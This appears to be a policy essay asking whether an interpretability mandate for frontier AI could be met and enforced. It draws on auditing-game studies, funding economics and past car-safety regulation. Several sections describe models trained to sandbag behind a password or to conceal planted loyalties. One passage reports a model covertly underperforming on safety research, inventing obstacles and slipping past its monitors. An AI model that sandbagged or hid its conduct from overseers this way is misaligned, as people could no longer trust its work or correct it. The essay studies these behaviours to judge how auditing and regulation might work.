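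These discoveries would interest any regulator, but they don't provide a hit rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases the tools missed. Running natural language autoencoders on every word of a long transcript also takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over longer stretches of text. Averaging helped reveal when a model had invented a fact, because the signal lasted for the whole invented passage, but it hid a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of an answer.

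Lie detection is also unsettled. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists among its open research questions whether several detectors together work better than one, and whether more sophisticated deception is easier or harder to detect.

### Auditing games

For an auditing game in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting biases in the system that graded it, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim. Those three could examine both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, so the game doesn't show how much access to the internals helped by itself.

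*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. Two "sandbagged", meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

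In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

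The probes worked better than reading transcripts, and they correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But double negatives triggered false alarms, and the team did not know how far to trust the readings. Training each model on a single correct answer was the most useful method. It restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

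Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of flattering users, in four models each. Most of the 56 models seldom admitted to the behavior when asked. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

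With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without reading the target model's internals. That tool used another AI model to write many fragments of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Every tool that used the internals did worse than this one.

Those tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 percent to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. But they lowered success by almost 4 percentage points on models trained more heavily not to disclose their behavior. One tool, which pushes a model's activations toward honesty, made models report faults they didn't have and led the investigator to follow false leads.

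Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a clearer advantage for reading a model's internals. On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those without, and could succeed without seeing the training data. But Dubach puts their success rate at only 12 to 15 percent. That is four to five times the rate of the other methods, so those must have succeeded about 3 percent of the time.

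So access to a model's internals has sometimes worked better than testing its behavior alone, and sometimes not. The investigator in *AuditBench*, Haiku, was a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often had useful evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it, so a stronger model might use the same tools better. For now, if a rule judged developers by auditing games, legislators could not assume that the winning method would involve interpretability. If they wanted to require understanding in particular, they would have to ask how much the internal evidence added to ordinary testing.

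The results also vary between attempts, a problem the Sixth Circuit might have recognized. With a sparse autoencoder, Haiku found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, so a developer that had to pass on a single attempt would have about an even chance. Human teams present a different problem, because a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the game.

### How many flaws an auditor must find

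A regulator could reduce the effect of luck by requiring more planted flaws. Suppose a developer claims that its auditors find at least 90 percent of them, and the regulator wants 95 percent confidence in that claim. If the true rate were 90 percent, the auditors would find all of *n* independent flaws with probability 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at *n* = 29, so a test with 29 flaws would support the claim only if the auditors found all of them. The table gives the number of planted flaws needed to support three detection rates, depending on how many the auditors miss.

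| Flaws missed | To support 80 percent | To support 90 percent | To support 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 14 | 29 | 299 |
| **1** | 22 | 46 | 473 |
| **2** | 30 | 61 | 628 |

*AuditBench* contains 56 models but only 14 behaviors, and an auditor that can find a behavior in one model may well find it in the others that share it. If the regulator counted only the behaviors as independent, even a perfect result would only just support a detection rate of 80 percent. Catching both sandbaggers in the British game would have supported a rate of only about 22 percent, which is why Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate.

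The regulator also has to include models without planted flaws, or an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than 10 percent of the time, the auditors would have to clear 29 such models without a mistake, bringing the total to 58. The British team spent 32 hours per model in its first phase, so the whole test would take about 1,850 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. A large developer could easily afford this, and AI investigators would make it cheaper.

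A bigger problem is that planted flaws may not resemble the ones that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. The training method still strongly affected how easy the quirks were to find with interpretability tools.

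Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model some extra training. Szablewski and colleagues also tried mixing the flaw into one of the model's original training stages, as might happen by accident. This often made the flaw harder to find. It was usually much harder still to find when a different model picked it up by training on the first model's answers.

Finding 29 flaws out of 29 would therefore support a 90 percent detection rate only for flaws planted in the same way. A regulator could plant flaws in many ways and require a pass on each. It could also select more realistic models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for realism and finds that they correlate with how easy the models are to audit. It also warns that researchers could over-optimize for the criteria.

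### What researchers now aim for

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would judge its work by progress on practical safety problems. A rule that made developers fully explain how a model works would therefore require something that a leading team no longer treats as its main goal.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) also argues that the field should judge itself by practical results. It says that other areas of machine learning matured by competing on shared benchmarks, while interpretability still lacks agreed standards. For 21.8 percent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful in practice, at least one reviewer criticized the work as not useful enough. Many studies also use small models and simplified tasks, so their findings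 may not apply to the systems people use.

Orgad and colleagues still see a need for interpretability, arguing that nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve without it. They propose judging a finding by whether it led someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and whether the result beat simpler methods such as changing the prompt.

A test rule could use this idea by requiring a developer to show that looking inside its model had revealed faults that a competent team testing only its behavior had missed. An examiner could measure this using a model with planted flaws, giving only one of two groups of investigators access to its internals. Present methods could sometimes pass such a test, as the natural language autoencoders did, but a success rate of 12 to 15 percent is far from a safety guarantee and well short of Anthropic's goal for 2027.

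### A proposed certificate for Britain

An anonymous, undated proposal would write an interpretability requirement into British law. Nobody could offer a high-risk AI system to users in the United Kingdom without an "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate for that system. Parliament would pass a short act, and ministers would set the details in regulations. The certificate would have five elements.

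The first is **risk-relevant coverage**. Developers would have to show "causal control over high-risk components", including those that enable a model to act independently or modify the system. This combines a list of dangers with a test of internal changes, and it depends on engineers being able to locate such components. But Sharkey and colleagues found that networks do not divide neatly into parts with one job each, so there might be no distinct component for a developer to identify.

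**Deception checks** would include a search for sandbagging. The British auditing game is the closest evidence on how well such a search works, and its investigators did worse than guessing.

The **robustness** element covers how a system behaves in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Examiners can test this from the outside, so a developer could pass without understanding how the system works.

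To prevent gaming, examiners would rotate secret tests, vary the questions and use several red teams. These rules govern how an examination is run, but they don't measure understanding. Secret tests would also make it hard for a developer to check its own compliance, which was the carmakers' complaint about the dummy. Examiners could reduce that problem by publishing the method and similar examples while keeping the actual questions secret.

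The last element is **access**. Examiners could study a system's parameters in a secure facility, but not change them. Taken literally, a read-only rule conflicts with the first element, because an examiner can verify causal control only by changing something inside the system and watching the effect. It would also rule out training the system on a correct answer, which was the British team's best way of exposing sandbaggers. Letting examiners alter a temporary copy inside the facility would solve both problems.

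The proposal sets no pass mark for any of the five. Under it, examiners should refuse a certificate if the evidence is incomplete, unreliable or open to gaming. All current evidence about the inside of a frontier model is incomplete, so a strict examiner would refuse every application. A more lenient examiner would have to decide how incomplete the evidence could be, and two examiners could reach different answers about the same model.

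## Would a mandate bring money, and would money shorten the wait?

A requirement that nobody can meet works as a ban until someone develops the methods to meet it. For it to do more than that, developers would have to spend much more on interpretability than they do now, and the extra spending would have to produce those methods years sooner. The increase in spending seems likely, at least under a law with a firm date, but it is much harder to judge whether it would speed up the research that much.

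### What interpretability gets now

Developers don't appear to publish what they spend on interpretability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team trying to understand what its own AI is doing. The field probably had between one hundred and a few hundred full-time researchers in 2025. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggests that everyone working on any kind of AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, though she calls her estimate rough.

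Private investors have funded interpretability without a mandate. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates the deal to February 2026. Anthropic invested in an earlier $50 million round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

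Public money is scarcer. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a shared facility that lets academics study the insides of large models. The UK AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund in 2025, but it covers alignment research in general.

These sums are small compared with what developers spend on everything else. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development budget at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than drug companies such as Merck and Eli Lilly spend. That is about $54 million a day, so Goodfire's largest funding round would cover less than three days. General Motors had put about $215 million into catalysts by 1975, which is well over $1 billion in today's money.

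If 300 people work on interpretability and each costs $1 million a year, including computing (both figures are guesses), the field spends $300 million a year. Ten times as much would be $3 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the three months to September 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic alone could pay for the increase with less than 5 percent of that.

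### Why developers might spend more, or less

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It classed 19 of them (24 percent) as mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic wrote most of these. The paper credits the company with 12, although that passage gives the total as 17, not 19. It suggests that Anthropic's focus on this research may reflect the company's history and values more than any commercial incentive. If so, a mandate would change the behavior of Anthropic's rivals more than its own.

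They also describe two ways regulation could affect a company's decision. A company may do less interpretability research because it worries that progress in the field will hasten burdensome rules that depend on it. Or it may expect such rules anyway and do more, to be ahead of its competitors when the rules arrive.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether legislators have committed to a date. Until they commit, developers have the same reason to keep quiet as carmakers had under California's early rules. Once the date is firm, a company that falls behind can lose its market to a competitor. So a long public debate about a possible mandate could be worse for research than either a firm law or no law at all.

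A fixed date would put a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a third of that rise depended on new models, a company in its position that had to delay those models by one quarter would lose $1.8 billion in revenue, twelve times what Goodfire raised.

But lost sales also reduce a developer's ability to pay for research. Nolan reports that Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter and ended it with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would last about two years with no revenue. Anthropic has also committed to some $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarizes press reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion. Developers could keep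 selling their existing models and use some of their computers for interpretability, so a ban on new releases wouldn't bankrupt them at once. But companies that depend on investors' faith in the next model could find it hard to raise money during a long wait.

Some of the research would pay for itself. The FAS memo points out that developers would like to correct outdated facts in a model, or delete secrets it has memorized, without retraining it. Current techniques tend to damage the model's performance in other ways, and a better understanding of how the model stores information might prevent this.

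A mandate would also change which research gets done. Only one of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues reviewed was mainly about "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, and only two were about designing systems to be safe from the start. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting both areas. A test rule based on auditing games would create demand for model organisms, since developers would need them for practice. It would do less for new designs, which take longer to become useful than a tool for today's networks.

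### When it pays to stay opaque

A developer that understands its model better can fix faults before anyone else finds them, but the same understanding may also make faults easier for a regulator to find. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this dilemma.

In the model, a firm uses an algorithm that may do something harmful, such as fixing prices, without the firm's knowledge. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how much effort to put into preventing misconduct. The regulator chooses how often to audit. The firm tries to keep this total as low as possible:

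expected cost = cost of explainability + cost of compliance + (chance of misconduct × chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects it × fine)

Explainability lowers the cost of compliance. If it has no effect on what auditors detect, the threat of audits always leads the firm to invest in explainability. But if it also helps the auditors, it raises the expected fine, and the firm has to weigh that against the lower cost of compliance.

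In an invented example, an algorithm has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, the regulator audits half of all firms, and the fine is $100 million. An auditor detects misconduct 40 percent of the time in an opaque algorithm and 80 percent of the time in an explainable one. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 million = $4 million for the opaque algorithm and $8 million for the explainable one. If explainability saves the firm only $3 million in compliance costs, the firm is $1 million worse off before paying to make the algorithm explainable. In the full model, the firm would also adjust its compliance effort. If explainability improves detection enough, the firm may spend money to make its algorithm less explainable than it would have been without regulation.

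Making firms disclose how explainable their algorithms are can help or hurt. A regulator may treat explainability as a sign of good behavior and reward firms with explainable algorithms by auditing them less. Or it may audit them more because those audits are more likely to succeed, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism".

Their results should worry supporters of Amodei's June 2026 plan. A developer has less incentive to build better tools if those tools help examiners find grounds to block its model. Lawsuits also weaken this incentive, because a developer that finds signs of deception inside its model creates a record that a victim's lawyer can request.

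When audits backfire in this way, Lambin and Raizonville recommend that governments consider either leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability. An interpretability requirement is such a standard, and under it a developer gains nothing from opacity, because an opaque AI model stays off the market. However, the firm in their economic model can buy any level of explainability if it pays enough. Their analysis therefore supports requiring firms to use known methods, but doesn't address whether firms would invent new ones.

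### The duty to explain a refused loan

The closest thing to a long-standing interpretability requirement is in American credit law. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people to the reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Its implementing rules require the specific, principal reasons, and official guidance suggests giving no more than four. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law, said that lenders may not use algorithms so complex that they can't give accurate reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute.

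The duty applies to single decisions, not to the whole model. Lenders could already comply when Congress imposed it. Many used scorecards, which give an applicant points for each of a dozen or so factors and add them up. The official guidance describes two ways to find the reasons for a low score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants.

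The two comparisons can give different answers, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of credit history** | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| **Existing debt** | 12 | 22 | 38 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls 15 points short on credit history and 10 on debt, so credit history is the main reason. The shortfalls are 20 and 26 when the comparison is with everyone, which makes debt the main reason. Both answers describe the scorecard accurately, because even when anyone can read the whole model, the main reason depends on whom the applicant is compared with.

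The law became harder to meet once lenders wanted to use machine learning, and some research followed. The credit bureau Equifax patented a neural network in which each input can push the score in only one direction, which lets a lender give reasons for a refusal. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a contest with Google and several universities to explain a model of home-equity loans. Start-ups such as Zest AI sold explanation software to lenders. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the funding for this work was due to the law, and explanation methods also had customers in medicine and elsewhere.

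The explanations may not be faithful, meaning that the factors they give may not be the ones that really caused the refusal. A popular method called SHAP estimates each factor's contribution by measuring how the score changes when the factor is added to different combinations of the others. This requires running the model on artificial applicants, some of whom are unlike any real person.

Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020. They built a classifier for German credit data that based its decisions on gender for real applicants and on a harmless rule for artificial ones. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, then often identified a harmless factor as the reason for the decisions. The experiment shows that an explanation can look reasonable and still be false, though few lenders would cheat so elaborately.

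Honest lenders face a milder problem. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that common explanation methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most, and that their users usually had no principled way to choose between them. The same year, the research group FinRegLab and Stanford academics tested tools from seven companies on credit models. Some tools reliably identified the factors behind a refusal, even in complex models, but others did not, and none was best at every task.

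The duty brought some money and produced some useful tools, but it didn't ensure that lenders used the good ones. An applicant who receives a list of four reasons can't tell whether they are the real reasons, and a regulator has to do a study like FinRegLab's to find out.

Lenders could also use simpler models, an option AI developers lack. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University entered FICO's contest with a model that people could read directly, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones. When the data consist of a few dozen facts about each borrower, a simple model can do nearly everything a complicated one does. Nobody has a simple model that can write software or hold a conversation as a frontier model does.

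### Ten times the money, but not ten times the speed

Doubling a research budget rarely doubles the rate of discovery. When many people work on the same problem, some repeat one another's work. The best ideas and researchers also tend to get money first, so later money goes to weaker ones. In a 1995 paper, the economist Charles Jones modeled this by making research output grow with effort raised to a power, which is below 1 when returns diminish.

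Some of the new money would go to higher pay. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that increases in US government research spending raised the salaries of scientists and engineers, because their number could not grow quickly. He calculated that studies that ignored this overstated the effect of the spending by 30 to 50 percent. Pay could easily rise in the same way in interpretability, which has a few hundred experienced people, although newcomers can probably learn it faster than they could learn to design a jet engine.

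Ideas may also become harder to find as a field matures. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping up the pace at which chips improved took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That change happened over decades, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if a young field's budget suddenly rose tenfold. Interpretability is young enough that it may still have plenty of easy discoveries left.

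As an illustration, suppose that the methods needed to meet a requirement are 12 years away at present spending, and that the speed of research grows with the square root of spending (an exponent of 0.5). Ten times the money would then make research about 3.2 times as fast and shorten the wait to 3.8 years. With an exponent of 0.25, research would be only 1.8 times as fast and the wait would be 6.7 years.

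Money can't hurry some steps at all. One experiment may depend on the result of another, and a safety check may have to run for a year because its purpose is to see what happens over a year. A carmaker that hired more chemists still had to drive a test car for 50,000 miles. If 4 of the 12 years are of this kind, only the other 8 shrink:

wait = 4 + 8 ÷ speed-up

With a power of 0.5, ten times the money now gives a wait of 6.5 years instead of 3.8. The table also shows the wait for larger budgets.

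| Spending | Power 0.5 | Power 0.25 | Power 0.5, 4 years fixed | Power 0.25, 4 years fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As now** | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **10 times** | 3.8 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| **100 times** | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

Cutting a fifteen-year wait to four years would require research to go 3.75 times as fast. If no step takes a fixed time regardless of funding, that would take 14 times the money when research speed rises as spending to the power 0.5, and almost 200 times when the power is 0.25. Starting from the guess of $300 million a year, the cost would be about $4 billion a year in the first case, which the leading developers could afford between them, and about $59 billion a year in the second, which is most of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate. Nobody has measured this power for interpretability, so a promise that a mandate would deliver the methods within a few years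 rests largely on a guess about it.

### Could AI do the research?

The shortage of trained people matters less if AI systems can do their work. A developer can then get more research done by running more copies of a model, spending the money on computing instead of salaries. The FAS memo said in 2025 that companies might use their most advanced systems this way.

Researchers began using AI models for parts of interpretability work early on. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, a task too tedious for a human team. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activity. Only a little over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is perfect.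 Much of the problem came from explaining neurons one at a time, so a stronger model than GPT-4 would not have fixed it without a better way of dividing up the network.

Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If AI can speed up research this much at a leading laboratory, it could presumably help with interpretability too.

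How much AI could help depends on how well researchers can specify the task. An AI agent can try thousands of changes to a training program overnight and keep those that raise the score. Interpretability has no agreed score. An agent told to maximize reconstruction, for example, would have kept training Bazzani and Mossing's tools after they had become less useful to an auditor. The regulator could use a good test of understanding as a pass mark and AI researchers could use it as a target, but inventing that test is among the least well-specified tasks in the field.

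An AI doing the research may also do it badly on purpose. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as capabilities research, and about 10 percent on matched tasks framed as safety research. The model did not say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

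The share of items completed on one set of tasks doesn't measure research speed, so it doesn't show that AI is only 10/16 as useful for safety research. The concealment is more worrying. OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. If a model does that while testing a new interpretability method, researchers may conclude that the method doesn't work and drop it. They can guard against this by repeating important experiments with other models or by hand, but then they lose some of the time the AI saved.

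The gap may not affect all interpretability research equally. OpenAI linked it to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. Labeling neurons gives a model little reason for such doubts, but training another model to conceal a secret loyalty might well raise them, and auditing games depend on models of that kind.

### Models that move away

METR's estimate has a less welcome side. The same speed-up that could help interpretability is already producing new models faster, and those may be harder to understand than the models on which researchers developed their methods. The wait depends on the difference between the two speeds:

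years to catch up = distance to cover ÷ (speed of research − speed at which models move away)

In another invented example, methods are 12 steps behind the newest models. Research covers 2 steps a year, and new models add 1, so researchers catch up in 12 years. The table shows what could happen if AI sped up one side or both.

| Effect of AI | Research, steps a year | Models, steps a year | Years to catch up |
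|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| **Doubles research on interpretability only** | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Doubles both** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Doubles model progress, speeds research by half** | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| **Doubles model progress only** | 2 | 2 | Never |

If AI helps equally with building models and explaining them, the wait still gets shorter. The wait stays the same or grows if AI is much better at building them, as one would expect if well-specified tasks are easier to automate.

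Compute spending is also growing so fast that a single increase in interpretability funding would not keep up for long. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At four times a year, spending grows tenfold in about 20 months. A mandate that multiplied interpretability budgets by ten would have to do so again less than two years later to keep pace.

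Some interpretability methods developed on small models still work on larger ones. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind applied such methods to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, to learn how it picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The methods found the components responsible, but the researchers' explanation of what those components did held only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with other letters. Finding the responsible components in a large model seems to be easier than explaining what they do.

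A change in model design could be more disruptive than a change in size. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, which people can read even if the steps don't show everything. In 2024 researchers at Meta trained a model to pass along its intermediate results as numbers instead of words. Such models could reason more efficiently, but people trying to follow their reasoning would no longer have the written steps to read.

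Under a mandate, a developer can keep the amount it has to explain from growing, because the requirement applies to the model it wants to sell. It can choose a model, stop changing it, and study it for as long as necessary. It can even choose a smaller one that is easier to explain. But a rule about deployment doesn't cover in-house models, so by the time the chosen model was certified, it might be several generations behind the ones the company's own staff were using.

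## Would the deadline hold?

Suppose a law sets a deadline for developers to pass a demanding test of how well they understand their models, and no developer can pass by then. The regulator can enforce the law and keep every new frontier model off the market, postpone the deadline, or lower the standard until someone passes. Enforcement would hurt customers and all the developers, including those that tried hardest to comply. Postponing the deadline or lowering the standard would reward developers that did little.

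Economists call such a rule time-inconsistent, because the government gains from making the threat but not from carrying it out. Developers can work this out when they set their research budgets, years before the deadline. If they expect relief, they will spend less, so fewer methods will exist when the deadline arrives and the argument for relief will be stronger.

### What a doubtful deadline is worth

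In an invented example, a research program would raise a developer's chance of complying from 20 to 60 percent, and exclusion from the market would cost the developer $10 billion. The program's value to the developer is:

value = increase in the chance of complying × cost of exclusion × chance that the deadline holds

If the deadline is certain to hold, the program is worth 0.4 × $10 billion = $4 billion. If the developer thinks a suspension is 90 percent likely, the program is worth a tenth of that, or $0.4 billion. A developer would pay $1.2 billion for the program only in the first case.

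Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, modeled how a firm would behave if it didn't know whether the government would give way. The firm can improve its product early and cheaply or at the last minute and expensively. The agency always wants to enforce the standard, because it answers to the congressional committee that wrote the law. The president weighs the cost to the whole country, and would prefer to grant relief if the firm has done little early work. But the firm doesn't know whether the president is strong enough to overrule the agency.

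A firm that decides not to comply will then miss the standard by a wide margin, because a near miss is its worst choice. The firm would have paid for most of the work, and even a strong president will enforce a standard that the firm almost meets. A regulator who sees every developer fall far short can't tell whether the standard was impossible or the developers fell short on purpose.

In Kleit's numerical examples, firms do the full amount of early work only if they think the chance of a strong president is below a certain limit. That limit is about 55 percent at best and about 43 percent in many cases. It falls to between 15 and 20 percent if the government cares little about the next period, perhaps because an election is approaching. Making last-minute compliance more expensive mostly lowers the limit too, because it makes enforcement more painful for the government as well as giving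 the firm more to fear. Kleit concluded that a government may need to be "less 'reasonable'" to make its threats believable.

### When one rival complies

If one developer meets the standard, the regulator can enforce the law without forcing every developer out of the market, and the other developers can no longer say that compliance is impossible. Suppose the chance of a suspension falls from 90 to 30 percent when a rival complies. The table shows what the research program is then worth, depending on how likely the developer thinks the rival is to succeed.

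| Rival's chance of complying | Chance that the deadline holds | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10 percent | $0.4 billion |
| **20 percent** | 22 percent | $0.88 billion |
| **60 percent** | 46 percent | $1.84 billion |
| **Certain** | 70 percent | $2.8 billion |

If the program costs $1.2 billion, two developers can settle into a stable situation where neither does the research or one where both do. If neither does it, each has a 20 percent chance of complying, and neither has a reason to start because the program would be worth only $0.88 billion to it, less than it costs. If both do it, each has a 60 percent chance and the program is worth $1.84 billion to each, so both continue. The example leaves out the customers a complying developer could win from its rival, which would make the research more attractive.

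The economic literature has moved in the same direction. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modeled the car industry as a single decision-maker facing a regulator that could not commit to a standard and did not know what the industry could achieve. In that model, the industry invests too little. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, added competition. The regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make compliance cheaper, and the regulator then sets the final standard based on what the firms have achieved.

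A firm's research can lead the regulator to set a tougher standard. That would raise the firm's own costs, which discourages research, but it would also raise its rivals' costs, which encourages it. A monopolist has no rivals, so it has only the reason to avoid research. In Puller's main example, a monopolist did no research when the regulator could change the standard afterwards, and society got 83 percent of the possible benefit instead of 98 percent. With two competing firms, research was only slightly lower than under a fixed standard, and society got 99 percent of the benefit.

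DuPont may have acted on the second motive. It spent more than $400 million developing substitutes for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and supported an international treaty to phase them out. Smaller manufacturers were far behind on substitutes. Puller reports that some analysts believed DuPont wanted the ban in order to win back a market that these competitors were taking.

But competition helps much less when rivals can copy an invention. In Puller's example with two firms, research fell by half when 40 percent of each firm's technology spilled over to the other, and stopped when 80 percent did. This is a problem for interpretability, because researchers publish methods that others can use without building a factory. Bazzani and Mossing trained their own natural language autoencoders the same year the method appeared. A developer that solved interpretability might lose its advantage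 within months, unless it kept the method secret or patented it.

Another difficulty arises if a company holds patents on what a standard requires. While California's regulators were writing a standard for cleaner petrol in 1991, the oil company Unocal gave them research results but did not mention its pending patents. The standard overlapped with those patents, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them. The first developer to comply with an interpretability requirement could similarly try to persuade the regulator to build the test around its own patented method.

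Puller warns that the numbers depend on the assumptions about costs and competition. In the model, any firm can also comply if it spends enough, so the results are better evidence of whether developers would try to comply than of whether they would succeed.

### The airbag rule

The history of the airbag shows what can happen when firms expect a deadline to move. The Department of Transportation first required seat belts in 1967, but too few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive" protection, which works without any action by the passenger. According to Lee and colleagues, the final rule of 1970 required this protection for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974.

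Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca complained to President Nixon about safety rules at a White House meeting in April 1971. That October the safety agency accepted an alternative that Ford had proposed, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Carmakers could use it until August 1975, when passive protection would become compulsory.

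General Motors had an airbag ready. It put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets in the 1973 model year, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from a supplier and sold airbags as an option on some larger cars from 1974. It sold only about 10,000 by 1976, although a car with airbags didn't need the hated interlock. Critics accused the company of hardly promoting the airbags. GM then stopped offering airbags and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

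Most carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that many drivers disconnected the wires. Congress banned interlock requirements that year and gave itself the power to veto future rules on passive protection.

The deadline then moved repeatedly, as the table shows.

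| Year | Who acted | Date for passive protection |
|---|---|---|
| **1970** | Safety agency | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
| **1972** | Safety agency | August 1975 |
| **1975** | Safety agency | August 1976 |
| **1976** | Transportation Secretary Coleman | Suspended indefinitely |
| **1977** | Transportation Secretary Adams | Model years 1982 to 1984, large cars first |
| **1981** | Safety agency | Delayed by a year, then repealed |
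| **1984** | Transportation Secretary Dole | Model years 1987 to 1990, in four steps |
| **1991** | Congress | Airbags in all new cars by model year 1998 and light trucks by 1999 |

William Coleman suspended the rule even though he found passive protection technically and economically feasible. He expected the public to resist it, as it had resisted the interlock, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, took office a few months later and reinstated a requirement.

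The 1981 repeal came from carmakers' plans to comply as cheaply as possible. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, explains that in 1977 the agency expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic seat belts in the rest. By 1981 manufacturers planned automatic belts for about 99 percent of cars, and most of these belts were easy to detach permanently. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, so it dropped the requirement.

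The Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified the repeal, in part because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. White wrote that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for withdrawing a rule, just as it must for adopting one. Courts can therefore make it harder for an agency to abandon its own deadline, though they can't stop Congress from changing the law.

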